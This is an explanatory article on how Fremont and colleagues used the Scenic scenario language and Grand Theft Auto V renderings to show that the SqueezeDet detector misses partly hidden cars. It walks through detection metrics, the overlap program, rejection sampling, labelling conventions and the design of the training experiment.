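# Overlapping-car failures of the SqueezeDet detector in Scenic scenes rendered in Grand Theft Auto V

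## The detector, the game and the scenario language

SqueezeDet is a small neural network that finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in images from a vehicle's camera. In *Scenic* (2018), Fremont, Ghosh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to try out a programming language, also called Scenic, for describing arrangements of objects, such as cars on a road. Their short programs placed cars at random, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V rendered the scenes as images for training and testing SqueezeDet. After training on 1,000 images of two cars anywhere on the road, the detector found 95.7% of the cars in new images of the same kind and 82.1% in images where one car partly hid the other.

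Both percentages are recall values averaged over eight training runs. Recall is one of several easily confused scores that researchers use for detectors.

### When a box counts as a detection

For each image, a detector returns a list of bounding boxes, which are upright rectangles around objects. Each predicted box has a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. Test images also come with labelled boxes that mark where the cars really are. Predicted and labelled boxes almost never match exactly, so scoring needs a rule for when they are close enough.

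The usual measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Fremont and colleagues follow common practice and count a predicted box as a detection of a car when its IoU with the car's labelled box is above 0.5. In each image, true positives (TP) are correct detections, false positives (FP) are predicted boxes that match no labelled car, and false negatives (FN) are labelled cars that no predicted box matches. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of cars that the detector finds.

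In an invented example, an image contains two cars. The nearer car's labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and the farther car's is 80 wide and 60 high. The detector returns three boxes. Box 1 is the right size for the nearer car but 10 pixels too far left. Box 2 is the right size for the farther car but 20 pixels too far right. Box 3 lies on bare road.

| Predicted box | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU | Outcome |
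|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on the nearer car | 90 × 80 = 7,200 | 8,800 | 0.82 | true positive |
| 2, on the farther car | 60 × 60 = 3,600 | 6,000 | 0.60 | true positive |
| 3, on bare road | 0 | not needed | 0 | false positive |

Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/2. If box 2 moves another 20 pixels to the right, it still covers half of the farther car, but the shared area drops to 2,400, the joint area grows to 7,200, and the IoU falls to 0.33. Box 2 is now a false positive and the farther car a false negative, so precision drops to 1/3 and recall to 1/2. Recall alone therefore cannot distinguish a car that got no box from one that got a badly placed box, so precision is needed too.

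Fremont and colleagues compute precision and recall for each image and then average over the test set. For two-car images, this gives the same recall as pooling all the cars, since every image has the same number of cars. Each of the two test sets held 400 images, or 800 cars. A recall of 95.7% leaves about 34 of the 800 cars undetected, and 82.1% leaves about 143.

Precision and recall depend on how many low-confidence boxes the detector keeps. Average precision (AP) removes this dependence by ranking all predicted boxes by confidence, going down the list, and recording the precision each time recall rises. Suppose that in the first version of the invented image the confidences are 0.9 for box 1, 0.6 for the box on bare road and 0.5 for box 2. The first box in the ranking is correct (precision 1 at recall 0.5), the second is wrong, and the third is correct (precision 2/3 at recall 1). AP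 is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. The plain precision of the same three boxes is 0.67. Fremont and colleagues warn that AP, despite its name, is not the mean precision over the test images. They report it for only one experiment, because the earlier work they compare against there used it.

### What SqueezeDet does in one pass

*SqueezeDet*, by Wu, Iandola and colleagues at Berkeley and the company DeepScale, presents a network designed for use in cars, where a detector must be fast and run on a low-power chip. An influential earlier family of detectors first proposed regions that might hold an object and then classified each one. SqueezeDet follows a detector named YOLO ("You Only Look Once") and does both in a single pass through one network. The trained model takes up 7.9 megabytes and processes 57.2 images a second on the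 graphics processor that Wu and colleagues used, compared with the 30 a second that a standard camera delivers.

The pass begins with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to produce a coarse map of features. Each position on the map corresponds to a point on a regular grid over the original image. At every grid point, the last layer starts from nine anchor boxes, reference rectangles whose fixed shapes Wu and colleagues chose to suit the objects in the training data. For each anchor, the layer outputs four numbers that shift and stretch it into a predicted box, one confidence score, and one probability for each of the three classes, which makes 72 numbers per grid point. A road image of 1,242 by 375 pixels has 1,672 grid points and therefore 15,048 predicted boxes.

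Wu and colleagues define SqueezeDet's confidence score as the probability that a predicted box holds an object, multiplied by the IoU between that box and the true one. The true box isn't available at test time, so the network estimates this product from what it learned in training. A high score should mean that the box contains an object and fits it well.

Nearly all of the 15,048 boxes are useless, and the useful ones tend to come in clusters because several neighbouring anchors produce boxes for the same car. SqueezeDet keeps the 64 boxes with the highest confidence and applies non-maximum suppression, which takes the most confident box, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes. This removes duplicates well when cars stand apart, but if a second car is close behind the first, its box may overlap the first car's box enough to be deleted too.

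Wu and colleagues tested the network on KITTI, a benchmark of real road images. Its AP for cars was 90.2 on the easy cases, 84.7 on the medium ones and 73.9 on the hard ones. These numbers are not directly comparable to the Berkeley results on game images, partly because the measure differs and partly because Wu and colleagues count a box as a localization error unless its IoU is above 0.7. One error they show is a missed car that was heavily cut off and overlapped with other cars. The weakness was therefore visible before anyone wrote a Scenic program about it, but one picture is not enough to estimate how often it occurs.

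### Why the images come from a game

Collecting road images is slow, and people have to draw the labelled boxes. Some of the most important situations, such as collisions, are rare or dangerous to photograph. A simulator produces many images with correct labels, and its user controls how often each situation occurs. Grand Theft Auto V, which Rockstar Games released for the PC in 2015, is suitable because its graphics are detailed and its world has many roads.

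*Driving in the Matrix*, a 2017 study by Johnson-Roberson and colleagues, found that networks trained only on images from Grand Theft Auto V can do well on real images. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) cite this finding in *Scenic*, the journal version of the Berkeley work. The Berkeley overlap experiments all used game images for both training and testing SqueezeDet, so they do not test this transfer to real images, and the 13.6-point gap in recall was measured only on rendered cars.

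Johnson-Roberson and colleagues collected their images by driving at random inside the game and capturing a picture at intervals. This gives plausible traffic but leaves the mix of situations to chance. Placing cars uniformly at random gives implausible scenes. Fremont and colleagues point out that if a dozen cars were placed this way, many would face sideways or backwards and some would stand inside one another. They wanted a way to specify "two cars on a road, sensibly placed" or "a badly parked car" and get as many varied examples as they liked.

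### What a Scenic program is

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. Its programs make random choices, so each program describes a distribution of results. Most such languages are used mainly for inference, in which the user supplies observations and the system works back to what probably produced them. Fremont and colleagues mainly use Scenic to draw samples from the distribution a program describes.

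Two words have fixed meanings in this work. A scene is one concrete arrangement of objects, with a position, heading, model and colour for each car and a time of day and weather for the whole. A scenario is a Scenic program, and therefore a distribution from which one can draw scenes. The shortest useful scenario for the game has three lines:

```
import gtaLib
ego = Car
Car
```

The first line loads a library that the Berkeley group wrote for the game. It records where the roads are, which way traffic flows at each point, and what a car is. The second line creates a car and gives it the special name `ego`, which makes it the camera car, and the game takes the picture from its position. The third line creates another car. The program doesn't specify where either car is, so the library's definition of `Car` places each one at a uniformly random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic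 there. Each run of the program gives a different scene, and nearly all of them look like something a driver could encounter.

The programmer adds phrases to make a scene more specific. `Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)` puts the car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera car and up to 10 metres to its left or right. Each pair of numbers in brackets stands for a value drawn uniformly at random from that range. The heading keeps its default, so the car still points along the road.

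The programmer can also state conditions that every scene must meet. If a program draws a number x uniformly between 0 and 1 and contains the line `require x > 0.5`, Scenic discards every run in which the condition fails, so x is distributed uniformly between 0.5 and 1. By default, the same mechanism requires objects to lie inside the workspace, not intersect, and be visible from the camera car. This is why the three-line program never produces two cars in the same spot, even though no line forbids it. A softer form, `require[0.5]`, makes a condition hold with at least the probability in brackets, which helps when a training set should contain a minimum share of some situation.

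Scenic programs can be narrow or broad. The narrowest fix every property and so reproduce a single scene. Adding the `mutate` statement to such a program applies random noise to the positions and headings. The three-line program above is at the broad end. Fremont and colleagues think the most useful programs lie in between, with much more structure than a random scene and much more variety than one scene with noise. The program for overlapping cars falls in this middle range.

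### The versions of the paper and its three demonstrations

The Scenic paper exists in four versions. *Scenic: Language-Based Scene Generation* first appeared as a Berkeley technical report in April 2018, and a revised manuscript with the same title is dated 24 September 2018. The conference version has a new subtitle, *A Language for Scenario Specification and Scene Generation*. The programme of PLDI 2019, a conference on programming language design and implementation, lists the talk for 24 June. Daniel Fremont, Tommaso Dreossi, Shromona Ghosh, Xiangyu Yue, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Sanjit Seshia wrote these three versions.

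Edward Kim joined them for the journal article, which *Machine Learning* published online in February 2022 and in its 2023 volume. The article extends the language to scenes that change over time and connects it to VerifAI, a toolkit that can search for situations in which a system fails. The notation differs slightly, with `(-10, 10)` becoming `Range(-10, 10)`.

The two-car results are identical in the September 2018 manuscript and the conference paper. But in the experiment that begins with a single failed image, the detector's precision before any retraining is 85.9 in the manuscript and 82.9 in the conference paper.

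All versions since the September manuscript demonstrate the same three uses of Scenic on SqueezeDet. For testing, the authors write a scenario for a particular condition, such as four cars in the rain at midnight, generate a test set from it, and see how well the detector does. For training on rare events, they write a scenario for a hard case and replace some ordinary training images with images generated from it, keeping the training set the same size. For debugging, they start from one image that the detector got wrong and vary some features of the scene while holding others fixed, to look for the features that matter. That image shows a single car that SqueezeDet reported as three, which is a different failure from losing a hidden car.

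The overlap result is part of the Scenic paper's work on training on rare events. Overlapping cars were chosen beforehand as an obviously hard case, not found by searching through failures, and the link to VerifAI came later. The main experiment started from the random-driving images of Johnson-Roberson and colleagues and replaced a small share of them with overlap images. The figures of 95.7% and 82.1% come from a companion experiment in the paper's appendix, which used Scenic's own two-car images instead of the random-driving images for a cleaner comparison between cars that overlap and cars that mostly do not.

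## Writing a scenario program that makes cars overlap

The two-car images and the overlap images in the companion experiment come from two Scenic programs that differ only in how they place the second car. Fremont and colleagues print the overlap program in the appendix of the conference paper. With different variable names and without the import line, it looks like this:

```
tilt = (-10 deg, 10 deg)
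ego = EgoCar with roadDeviation tilt

near = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(tilt)

side = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * (1.25, 2.75)
Car beyond near by side @ (4, 10), with roadDeviation resample(tilt)
```

The program creates three cars. The first carries the camera, so each image shows the other two.

### The program line by line

The first line draws an angle uniformly between −10 and 10 degrees and stores it as `tilt`. The second line creates the camera car as an `EgoCar`, a version of `Car` fixed to the model that the group's link to the game uses for the camera car. The line gives no position, so the car is placed at a random point on a road by default. `roadDeviation` is the angle between a car's heading and the direction of traffic at its position, so the camera car points within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic.

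The third line creates the nearer of the two cars. The word `visible` replaces the default position with a random point in the camera car's field of view. The word is redundant because Scenic discards scenes with an out-of-view car anyway, but Fremont and colleagues note that it helps guide the sampling. Without it, Scenic would try points on roads all over the map, and very few of them would be in front of the camera.

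The nearer car also deviates from its road by up to 10 degrees, and `resample(tilt)` draws a fresh angle for it. A Scenic variable holds a single drawn value, so if the program used plain `tilt` for all three cars, they would all deviate by the same angle in any one scene. Fremont and colleagues give a simpler example, in which x is a random number between 0 and 1. The point `x @ x` always lies on the diagonal of the unit square because both coordinates use the same draw.

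The next line chooses a sideways offset. `Uniform(1.0, -1.0)` picks one of its two values with equal probability, and the program multiplies it by a distance between 1.25 and 2.75 metres. The offset is to the right if the product is positive and to the left if it is negative. A single range from −2.75 to 2.75 would often put the second car almost directly behind the first, where the camera could see little or nothing of it.

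The last line creates the farther car and positions it with `beyond`, whose full form is `beyond A by O from B`. Scenic sets up coordinate axes at A, with one axis pointing directly away from B, and applies the offset O in those axes. If the program omits `from B`, Scenic uses the camera car as B. In `side @ (4, 10)`, `side` is therefore the shift to the side and `(4, 10)` gives the distance past the nearer car, both as seen from the camera.

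Scenic also has `behind`, which places a car relative to the heading of the car in front. On a bend, where the nearer car may be at an angle to the camera, a car placed `behind` it could appear next to it in the picture. `beyond` always places the second car farther along the camera's line of sight, where it must be for the first car to hide part of it.

`beyond` sets only the car's position. Scenic works out the position first, because the library's default heading adds `roadDeviation` to the direction of traffic there, so the two cars can face different ways. On a two-way road, a sideways shift of 2 metres or more can put the farther car in the opposite lane, facing the camera.

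### Requirements that the program does not state

Scenic's default requirements prevent the two cars from occupying the same space and, because the workspace in this library is the road, keep the farther car from standing in a field. The program doesn't need to state either constraint.

By default, every car must be visible. In the extended version of the paper, Fremont and colleagues define an object as visible when its outline on the ground touches the viewer's field of view, which for cars in the game library is a sector 80 degrees wide and 30 metres deep. The definition ignores anything in between, so a car completely hidden by another still counts as visible. So only the program's sideways offset keeps the farther car in sight.

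When a scene breaks a requirement, Scenic discards it and generates a completely new one instead of moving a badly placed car. This method is called rejection sampling. The ranges in the program therefore describe the scenes Scenic tries, and the scenes it keeps can have a different distribution.

The difference can be estimated with a rough calculation that is not in the Scenic paper. It assumes that the cars are 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long and point along the line of sight. The program measures distances between the cars' centres, so two cars collide if the gap is below 4.5 metres and the sideways offset is below 2 metres. Ruling out collisions removes about 1 in 24 of the combinations that the program can draw. The visibility requirement has a larger effect because the farther car's outline must reach into the 30-metre sector. If the nearer car is 20 metres away, every gap from 4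 to 10 metres is possible. At 25 metres, only gaps up to about 7 metres are possible, and beyond about 28 metres, none are. The finished set therefore contains more near cars and short gaps than the program's ranges alone would produce.

Rejection sampling wastes work when most scenes fail, so Scenic first prunes the positions it samples from. The simplest pruning applies to the camera car, which has a uniformly random position on the road and must fit entirely within it. If the car is 2 metres wide, its centre must be at least 1 metre from the road's edge, so Scenic removes the outer 1-metre strip before sampling. Scenic can also prune using headings and widths. For a scene with three lanes of dense traffic, for example, it can drop narrow stretches of road that have no other road close by.

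Pruning removes only positions that would have led to a rejected scene, so the accepted scenes keep the same distribution. In the journal article, Fremont and colleagues explain that Scenic can prune because a program may not branch on a random value, except in code that controls how agents move over time. Scenic can therefore work out how the random quantities depend on each other before it draws any of them. Pruning cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more in some of their experiments. They report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. If a program's requirements are impossible to meet, the sampler never stops.

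### When one car hides part of the other

The program does not explicitly require the two cars to overlap in the image. Whether they do depends on the offset, the gap and the distance to the camera. The following geometry is also not from the Scenic paper.

Treat each car as a flat upright panel of width w that faces the camera. The nearer panel is at distance d, straight ahead. The farther one is a distance s behind it and has a sideways offset x, measured between the centres. A line of sight that just grazes the edge of the nearer panel is w/2 from the centre line at distance d. By the time it reaches the farther panel, at distance d + s, it is (w/2)(d + s)/d from the centre line. The inner edge of the farther panel is at x − w/2. The panels overlap in the image if this inner edge lies inside the grazing line:

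x − w/2 < (w/2)(d + s)/d

which simplifies to

x < (w/2)(2 + s/d)

For w = 2 m, d = 20 m and s = 6 m, the limit is 2.3 metres. A distance of 20 metres is typical for the nearer car, since half the area of a 30-metre sector lies beyond 21 metres. The program draws offsets up to 2.75 metres, so in some of its scenes the two cars appear side by side with a gap between them.

The same model gives the share of the farther car that the nearer one hides, and the IoU between the two cars' full boxes. If both cars are 1.5 metres tall and the camera is at the same height, their tops line up in the image, and the farther car's box is scaled by 20/26 relative to the nearer car's. The focal length does not matter because it scales both boxes equally.

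| Sideways offset | Share of farther car hidden | IoU of the two full boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 53% | 0.24 |
| 1.50 m | 40% | 0.17 |
| 1.75 m | 28% | 0.11 |
| 2.00 m | 15% | 0.06 |
| 2.25 m | 3% | 0.01 |
| 2.50 m | 0% | 0 |

The smallest offset that the program allows hides about half of the farther car, but the IoU of the boxes is only 0.24. For flat cars of this size and an offset of at least 1.25 metres, no combination of the distances d and s gives an IoU above about 0.24.

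Overlap is more common for real cars than for flat ones because real cars have length. The back of the nearer car is closer to the camera than its centre, so it blocks more of the view, and the far end of the other car extends towards the middle of the image. For box-shaped cars 4.5 metres long, seen from behind at the same distances, the offset limit for overlap rises from 2.3 to about 2.6 metres. The IoU at an offset of 1.25 metres stays close to 0.25. With the nearer car at 20 metres, and averaged over all gaps from 4 to 10 metres, about 27% of the offsets give no overlap for flat cars and about 7% for box-shaped ones. The library picks each car's model at random from 13, so the true share varies from scene to scene, but it is probably closer to 7%.

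The opposite problem, a car that the camera cannot see at all, is possible but rare. If the cars are treated as flat, the nearer one completely hides the farther one when x is at most (w/2)(s/d). Even with the smallest offset of 1.25 metres and the largest gap of 10 metres, the nearer car must be within 8 metres of the camera for this to happen. Only 7% of the area of the 30-metre sector is that close, and even there most combinations of offset and gap leave part of the farther car in view.

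### The two-car program and the measured overlap

The program for the comparison set, again with a renamed variable, places both cars in the same way:

```
tilt = (-10 deg, 10 deg)
ego = EgoCar with roadDeviation tilt
Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(tilt)
Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(tilt)
```

The camera car, headings and default requirements are the same as before, but the second car gets a random point in the field of view, independent of the first car's. Both programs use the library's defaults for car models, colours, weather and time of day.

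Some of these scenes still contain overlapping cars. As a rough estimate, suppose two flat cars, each 2 metres wide, stand 15 and 25 metres from the camera in independent random directions within the 80-degree field of view. They overlap in the image about 15% of the time. Cars in the actual scenes should overlap more often, because they have length and the road confines them to a narrower range of directions.

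To measure overlap, Fremont and colleagues generated 1,000 training images from each program and plotted the distribution of IoU in both sets. The two-car set contained some overlapping cars, but its average overlap was much lower than that of the overlap set. They note that the plot uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large differences look small. They conclude that the overlap images are highly "untypical" of what the two-car program produces. A detector trained only on the two-car set therefore gets far fewer examples of partly hidden cars than one trained on the overlap set.

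Because the two-car program has no minimum sideways offset, it can occasionally put one car directly behind the other, which the average does not show. In the flat-car model with distances of 20 and 26 metres, the farther car would then be completely hidden, while the IoU of the two full boxes would be 0.59, well above anything the overlap program can produce in that model. The overlap program aims to produce a difficult but visible car, which a high IoU does not guarantee.

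### Choosing the ranges and adding a requirement

Fremont and colleagues chose the sideways offset so that the farther car would be at least partly visible. Changing the offset range changes how much of that car is hidden. Since s/d is positive, the limit (w/2)(2 + s/d) is always greater than w, so any offset smaller than the cars' width produces an overlap at every distance. Replacing `(1.25, 2.75)` with `(1.25, 2)` would therefore remove nearly all side-by-side scenes, but also many of the scenes in which the nearer car covers only a thin strip of the other. Offsets of 0.5 to 1 metre would hide 90% to 65% of the farther car at the example distances, making the test much harder.

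Recall measured on such images depends on the chosen ranges as much as on the detector. The 82.1% on the overlap set is an average over scenes with anything from half-hidden cars to cars that barely touch in the image or do not touch at all. The scenes without overlap are presumably easier, so they probably make the effect of overlap look a little smaller than it is.

The other option is to keep the wide range and require overlap explicitly. An ordinary Scenic program cannot check whether the cars overlap and move one if they do not, because it cannot branch on a random value. A `require` statement can instead reject scenes in which the cars do not overlap. The following sketch uses the `Range` notation of the journal article, which also writes `(x, y)` for `x @ y`, although the older `@` form is still legal. The last three statements are additions to the published program.

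```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model

tilt = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)
ego = EgoCar with roadDeviation tilt

near = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(tilt)

side = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
far = Car beyond near by (side, Range(4, 10)),
    with roadDeviation resample(tilt)

half1 = near.width / (2 * (distance to near))
half2 = far.width / (2 * (distance to far))
require abs(relative heading of (angle to far) from (angle to near)) < half1 + half2
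```

The first line loads the library for the game and replaces the older `import gtaLib`. The farther car now has a name, `far`, so that the requirement can refer to it. `half1` and `half2` are half the angular widths of the two cars as seen from the camera car, in radians. The requirement makes Scenic reject the scene if the angle between the directions to the two cars is larger than their sum. For the example distances, this gives the same limit of 2.3 metres as the flat-car formula.

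The requirement ignores the length of the cars, so it rejects some scenes in which long cars overlap slightly. It should accept hardly any scenes without overlap. It adds only a few attempts per scene, since most of the published program's scenes already pass it. A tester who wants a small share of side-by-side pairs in the set could write the softer `require[0.9]` instead.

The default requirements can also be changed through each object's properties: `allowCollisions` can permit a crash scene, and `requireVisible` can permit a car that starts out of view. The 30-metre limit on the field of view is a default of the `Car` class, and Fremont and colleagues raise it to 60 metres in their program for bumper-to-bumper traffic. Doing the same in the overlap program would stop Scenic from discarding distant pairs with long gaps. It would also add many smaller cars to the images, so a drop in recall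 could come from distance as well as overlap.

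## Rendering the scenes in the game and labelling the images

A scene sampled from the overlap program is only a list of properties. To render these scenes as images, Fremont and colleagues built an interface to Grand Theft Auto V on top of DeepGTAV, a plugin that lets the game serve as a test environment for self-driving software. The game loads the plugin when it starts, and the plugin waits for another program to connect and send commands. The group sent commands to create the cars and set the time of day and weather, then captured the view from the camera car.

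### Cars, weather and image size

Grand Theft Auto V has more than 300 vehicle models. The group's library uses 13 varied ones, each equally likely. Car colours follow statistics for North America that the paint maker DuPont published in 2012. The time of day is uniform over 24 hours, so dark images are common. The weather is one of 14 types in the game, such as clear or snow, and milder types are more likely.

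Weather and time of day affect the detector's scores. In the September 2018 manuscript, Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 images of one to four cars with the default weather and times, then tested it on sunny noon scenes and rainy midnight scenes. Precision was 88.5% at noon and 78.9% at midnight, while recall fell only from 96.1% to 95.0%. The main effect of the rain and darkness was that the detector returned more extra boxes. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since the default weather makes rain less likely than sunshine.

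The game produced images of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels, which Fremont and colleagues resized to SqueezeDet's input size of 1,248 by 384, about a fifth as many pixels. This reduced the width to 65% of the original and the height to 32%. They do not mention cropping. If they kept the whole picture, every car came out about half as tall, relative to its width, as it should be.

Resizing the image does not change IoU, because it scales the intersection and the union by the same factor, but it makes the farther car very small. If the game camera has the 80-degree horizontal view that Scenic assumes, a car 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 26 metres fills about 88 by 66 pixels in the original image and 57 by 21 after resizing. SqueezeDet's grid points are roughly 17 pixels apart, so the car is little more than one grid row high. A box of the right size placed 7 pixels too high or too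 low has an IoU of only 0.5.

### A road map made from a picture

Scenic needs a map of the roads and the direction of traffic, but the game does not provide its map in a form other programs can read. Fremont and colleagues reconstructed an approximate map from a schematic bird's-eye picture of the game world. They converted the picture to black and white, which left the roads white and everything else black. They then used an edge-detection filter to mark the borders between white and black as curbs.

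Each pixel also has to be matched to a position in the game. According to Scenic's documentation, the map code takes the size of one pixel in game units and the game coordinates of the picture's bottom-left corner. If a pixel is 2 metres wide and the picture's left edge is at −4,000, a point 300 pixels from it has the coordinate −4,000 + 300 × 2 = −3,400.

To work out traffic direction, the group's program pairs each curb point with the nearest curb point on the other side of the road. It assumes that traffic flows at right angles to the line between the two points, in opposite directions on either side of the midpoint. For example, if the points lie 8 metres apart on an east–west line, the road runs north–south. With traffic on the right, cars in the eastern 4 metres head north and cars in the western 4 metres head south. Fremont and colleagues found this more robust than using the direction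 of the edges in the picture.

The rule assumes a two-way road. On a one-way carriageway with a curb on each side, half of the cars would face the wrong way. The images could still be used to test a car detector, but the error changes how often they show the front of a car instead of the back.

### Removing misplaced cars by hand

Because the map was imperfect, some scenes had cars on pavements or on the strip between carriageways. Scenic's checks relied on the same map, so they could not catch these errors. According to Scenic's release notes, versions before 3.0 also tested only whether all the corners of an object lay inside a region, so a car standing across a narrow traffic island could pass.

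Fremont and colleagues looked through the generated images and removed those with misplaced cars. They say a more open simulator would make this step unnecessary. They do not report how many images they removed or what rules they followed, so the filtering could have biased the image set.

Poor visibility is one possible source of labelling error. People easily notice a car on the pavement in daylight, but they may overlook one that is far away, in the dark or behind another car. A reviewer might also discard an image because the farther car is so hard to see that it seems to be missing. That would remove some of the hardest cases and raise the measured recall on the overlap set.

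The filter may also remove a larger share of images from the two-car set than from the overlap set. If 5% of the positions on the map were wrong, nearly 10% of two-car images would contain at least one misplaced car, because the cars' positions are largely independent. In the overlap set the two cars stand close together, so their positions tend to be both right or both wrong, and the share would be closer to 5%. The two sets would then end up with somewhat different mixes of roads and backgrounds.

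None of this is likely to explain the whole gap in recall between the two sets. To lower a true recall of 95.7% to 82.1% by itself, the filter would have had to remove about 1,260 overlap images in which the detector found both cars, and none in which it missed one. A bias of a few percentage points is more plausible, and it could raise or lower the measured recall. A tester can measure this bias by keeping the removed images and scoring the detector with and without them.

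### What the label of a half-hidden car covers

Each image also needs a labelled box for every car. Fremont and colleagues say only that the box indicates an object's position, not whether the box for a partly hidden car covers the whole car or just the visible part.

A program can use a car's position and dimensions to calculate where the car's corners fall in the image. This gives a box around the whole car, even when another object hides part of it. If the program has data on which object each pixel shows, it can instead draw a box around only the car's visible pixels.

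A later version of the plugin, Inha-HCI's *DeepGTAV*, provides data for both methods. It is a copy of the code behind the PreSIL dataset, and it outputs images, simulated laser scans, a depth value for each pixel and a stencil that marks the kind of object each pixel shows. It also writes labels in the format of the KITTI benchmark, which has a field for how much of an object is hidden, so a tester can report recall separately for clear and partly hidden cars. The Scenic paper gives no such breakdown.

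The difference between the two kinds of box can be calculated for the flat cars used earlier, with the nearer car 20 metres from the camera and the farther one 6 metres behind it. If the camera is level with the roofs, the nearer car hides a full-height strip of the farther one, so the visible-part box lies inside the whole-car box and their IoU equals the visible share of the farther car. The last two columns below give the largest sideways error, in pixels of the resized image, at which a box of the right size still reaches an IoU of 0.5. This error is always a third of the label's width.

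| Sideways offset | Share of farther car hidden | IoU of whole-car and visible-part boxes | Error allowed, whole-car label | Error allowed, visible-part label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 53% | 0.475 | 19 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 1.50 m | 40% | 0.600 | 19 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 1.75 m | 28% | 0.725 | 19 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 2.00 m | 15% | 0.850 | 19 pixels | 16 pixels |

A box must therefore be positioned more accurately to match a visible-part label. The convention matters even more when the detector and the labels follow different ones. In the top row, a box that outlines the whole car perfectly would not match a visible-part label, because 0.475 is below the threshold. The car would count as missed and the box as a false positive. The same happens if the detector outlines the visible part and the label covers the whole car.

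When the nearer car is 20 metres away, it hides more than half of the farther one in about 7% of scenes, averaged over all the gaps and offsets in the overlap program. In a test set of 400 images, that is 28 cars, or 3.5 points of recall. Slightly misplaced boxes would lower recall further, so a mismatch could explain a noticeable part of the 13.6-point gap, though probably not most of it.

A mismatch can arise even when the same program labels the training and test images. If few cars in the training set are partly hidden, the detector has little chance to learn which convention the labels follow for such cars. Training it on overlap images would teach it both the convention and how to recognize half-hidden cars, and either or both could cause a rise in recall. A mismatch is more likely with a detector trained on the random-driving images, because a different group labelled those.

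In the published plot, the IoU between the two cars' boxes is higher in the overlap set, which fits whole-car labels better than visible-part labels. In the flat-car model, the whole-car boxes of a partly hidden pair overlap, while the visible-part boxes only touch. The plot doesn't settle which labels were used, though. If the camera was a little higher than the roofs, a strip of the farther car's roof would show above the nearer car, so a box around the visible pixels would be as wide as the whole car and both conventions would give the same result.

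The choice of labels also affects cars that the camera cannot see at all. Whole-car labels still give such a car a box, which any detector will almost certainly miss, while visible-part labels leave it out of the count. In a test set of 800 cars, each hidden car with a box would lower recall by 0.125 percentage points. The two-car program can occasionally produce such a car, so whole-car labels would slightly lower recall on its test set and make the gap to the overlap set look smaller.

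### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Scenic is still under active development. PyPI, the Python package index, lists a release dated 7 May 2026 and also offers version 3.1.1. Scenic's documentation for the 3.x series still includes the Grand Theft Auto V model and points to a separate plugin for importing scenes and capturing images. According to Scenic's *Supported Simulators*, the examples that come with the language include all the scenarios from the paper.

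It is less certain that the whole chain still runs, since this documentation does not list the game versions that the interface supports. The installation instructions for DeepGTAV require version 1.0.1180.2 of the game or older, and explain how to start the game without updating it. The original DeepGTAV code was last changed in January 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The Berkeley plugin builds on that code, so it probably needs an old version of the game too.

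The published programs also need changes to run in Scenic 3.0, which requires the word `new` before each object that a program creates, as well as the `Range` notation. A tester can make these changes or install an older release of Scenic.

Two other changes in Scenic 3.0 affect which scenes a program produces. Objects no longer have to be visible from the camera car by default. Unless the game library restores the old rule, the overlap program could therefore place the farther car beyond the 30-metre limit. The last statement of the program could restore the requirement like this:

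```
new Car beyond near by (side, Range(4, 10)),
    with roadDeviation resample(tilt),
    with requireVisible True
```

This still does not reproduce the old behaviour exactly, because visibility checks in Scenic 3.0 account for objects in the way by tracing rays from the viewer to each object's precise shape. Scenic now rejects a scene in which one car completely hides another, while the 2018 version accepted such scenes. This improves an overlap test by removing cars that no detector could find. Scenic 3.0 can also save sampled scenes in a compact form and restore them later, so a group could publish its exact test scenes, including those it filtered out.

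As of September 2025, Scenic had interfaces to Grand Theft Auto V, the driving simulators CARLA and LGSVL, the robotics simulator Webots, the flight simulator X-Plane and a simple built-in physics simulator. CARLA is the natural choice for road scenes because it is open source. In August 2026, its documentation included a tutorial on writing Scenic scenarios.

CARLA would also remove the main cause of the hand filtering. Scenic reads CARLA's roads from files in OpenDRIVE, a standard format for describing road networks, so nobody has to guess curbs and traffic directions from a picture. However, repeating the overlap experiment in CARLA would change the graphics, car models and roads, so the new recall figures would not be directly comparable with those from 2018.

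## Testing whether overlap makes the detector miss cars

Fremont and colleagues chose overlapping cars because they expected a detector to struggle with them. To test whether overlap itself causes missed cars, they used the two-car program to generate a second set of images that resembled the overlap images in every other way.

They generated 1,000 training images and 400 separate test images from each program. They then built training sets of 1,000 images in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the images came from the overlap program and the rest from the two-car program. They trained SqueezeDet eight times for each proportion, redrawing the training images each time, and scored the trained networks on both test sets. Training lasted up to 5,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the training set at their usual batch size of 20 images.

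Overlap images replaced some of the two-car images, so the training sets differ in their mix but not in size. If the group had instead added 300 overlap images to 1,000 two-car images, a better score could have come simply from having more data. Fremont and colleagues also point out that a simulator can supply as many images as anyone wants, so training is the limiting factor. The practical question is which images to put into a set of a given size.

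### Why both sets come from Scenic

When a detector does worse on one dataset than on another, the cause could be almost any difference between them, such as the camera height, the image quality, the labelling rules or the number of cars in each picture. In Fremont and colleagues' main experiment, SqueezeDet trained on random-driving images had a much higher recall on the overlap images than on other random-driving images. They suggest this is because every overlap image contains exactly two cars, while a random-driving image can contain many. If so, the result doesn't show that overlap makes cars easier to find.

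The number of cars cannot have this effect in the two-car experiment, because every image in both sets shows two cars. The same game renders both sets, and the two programs use the same camera car, range of headings and library defaults for everything else. They differ only in where they place the second car.

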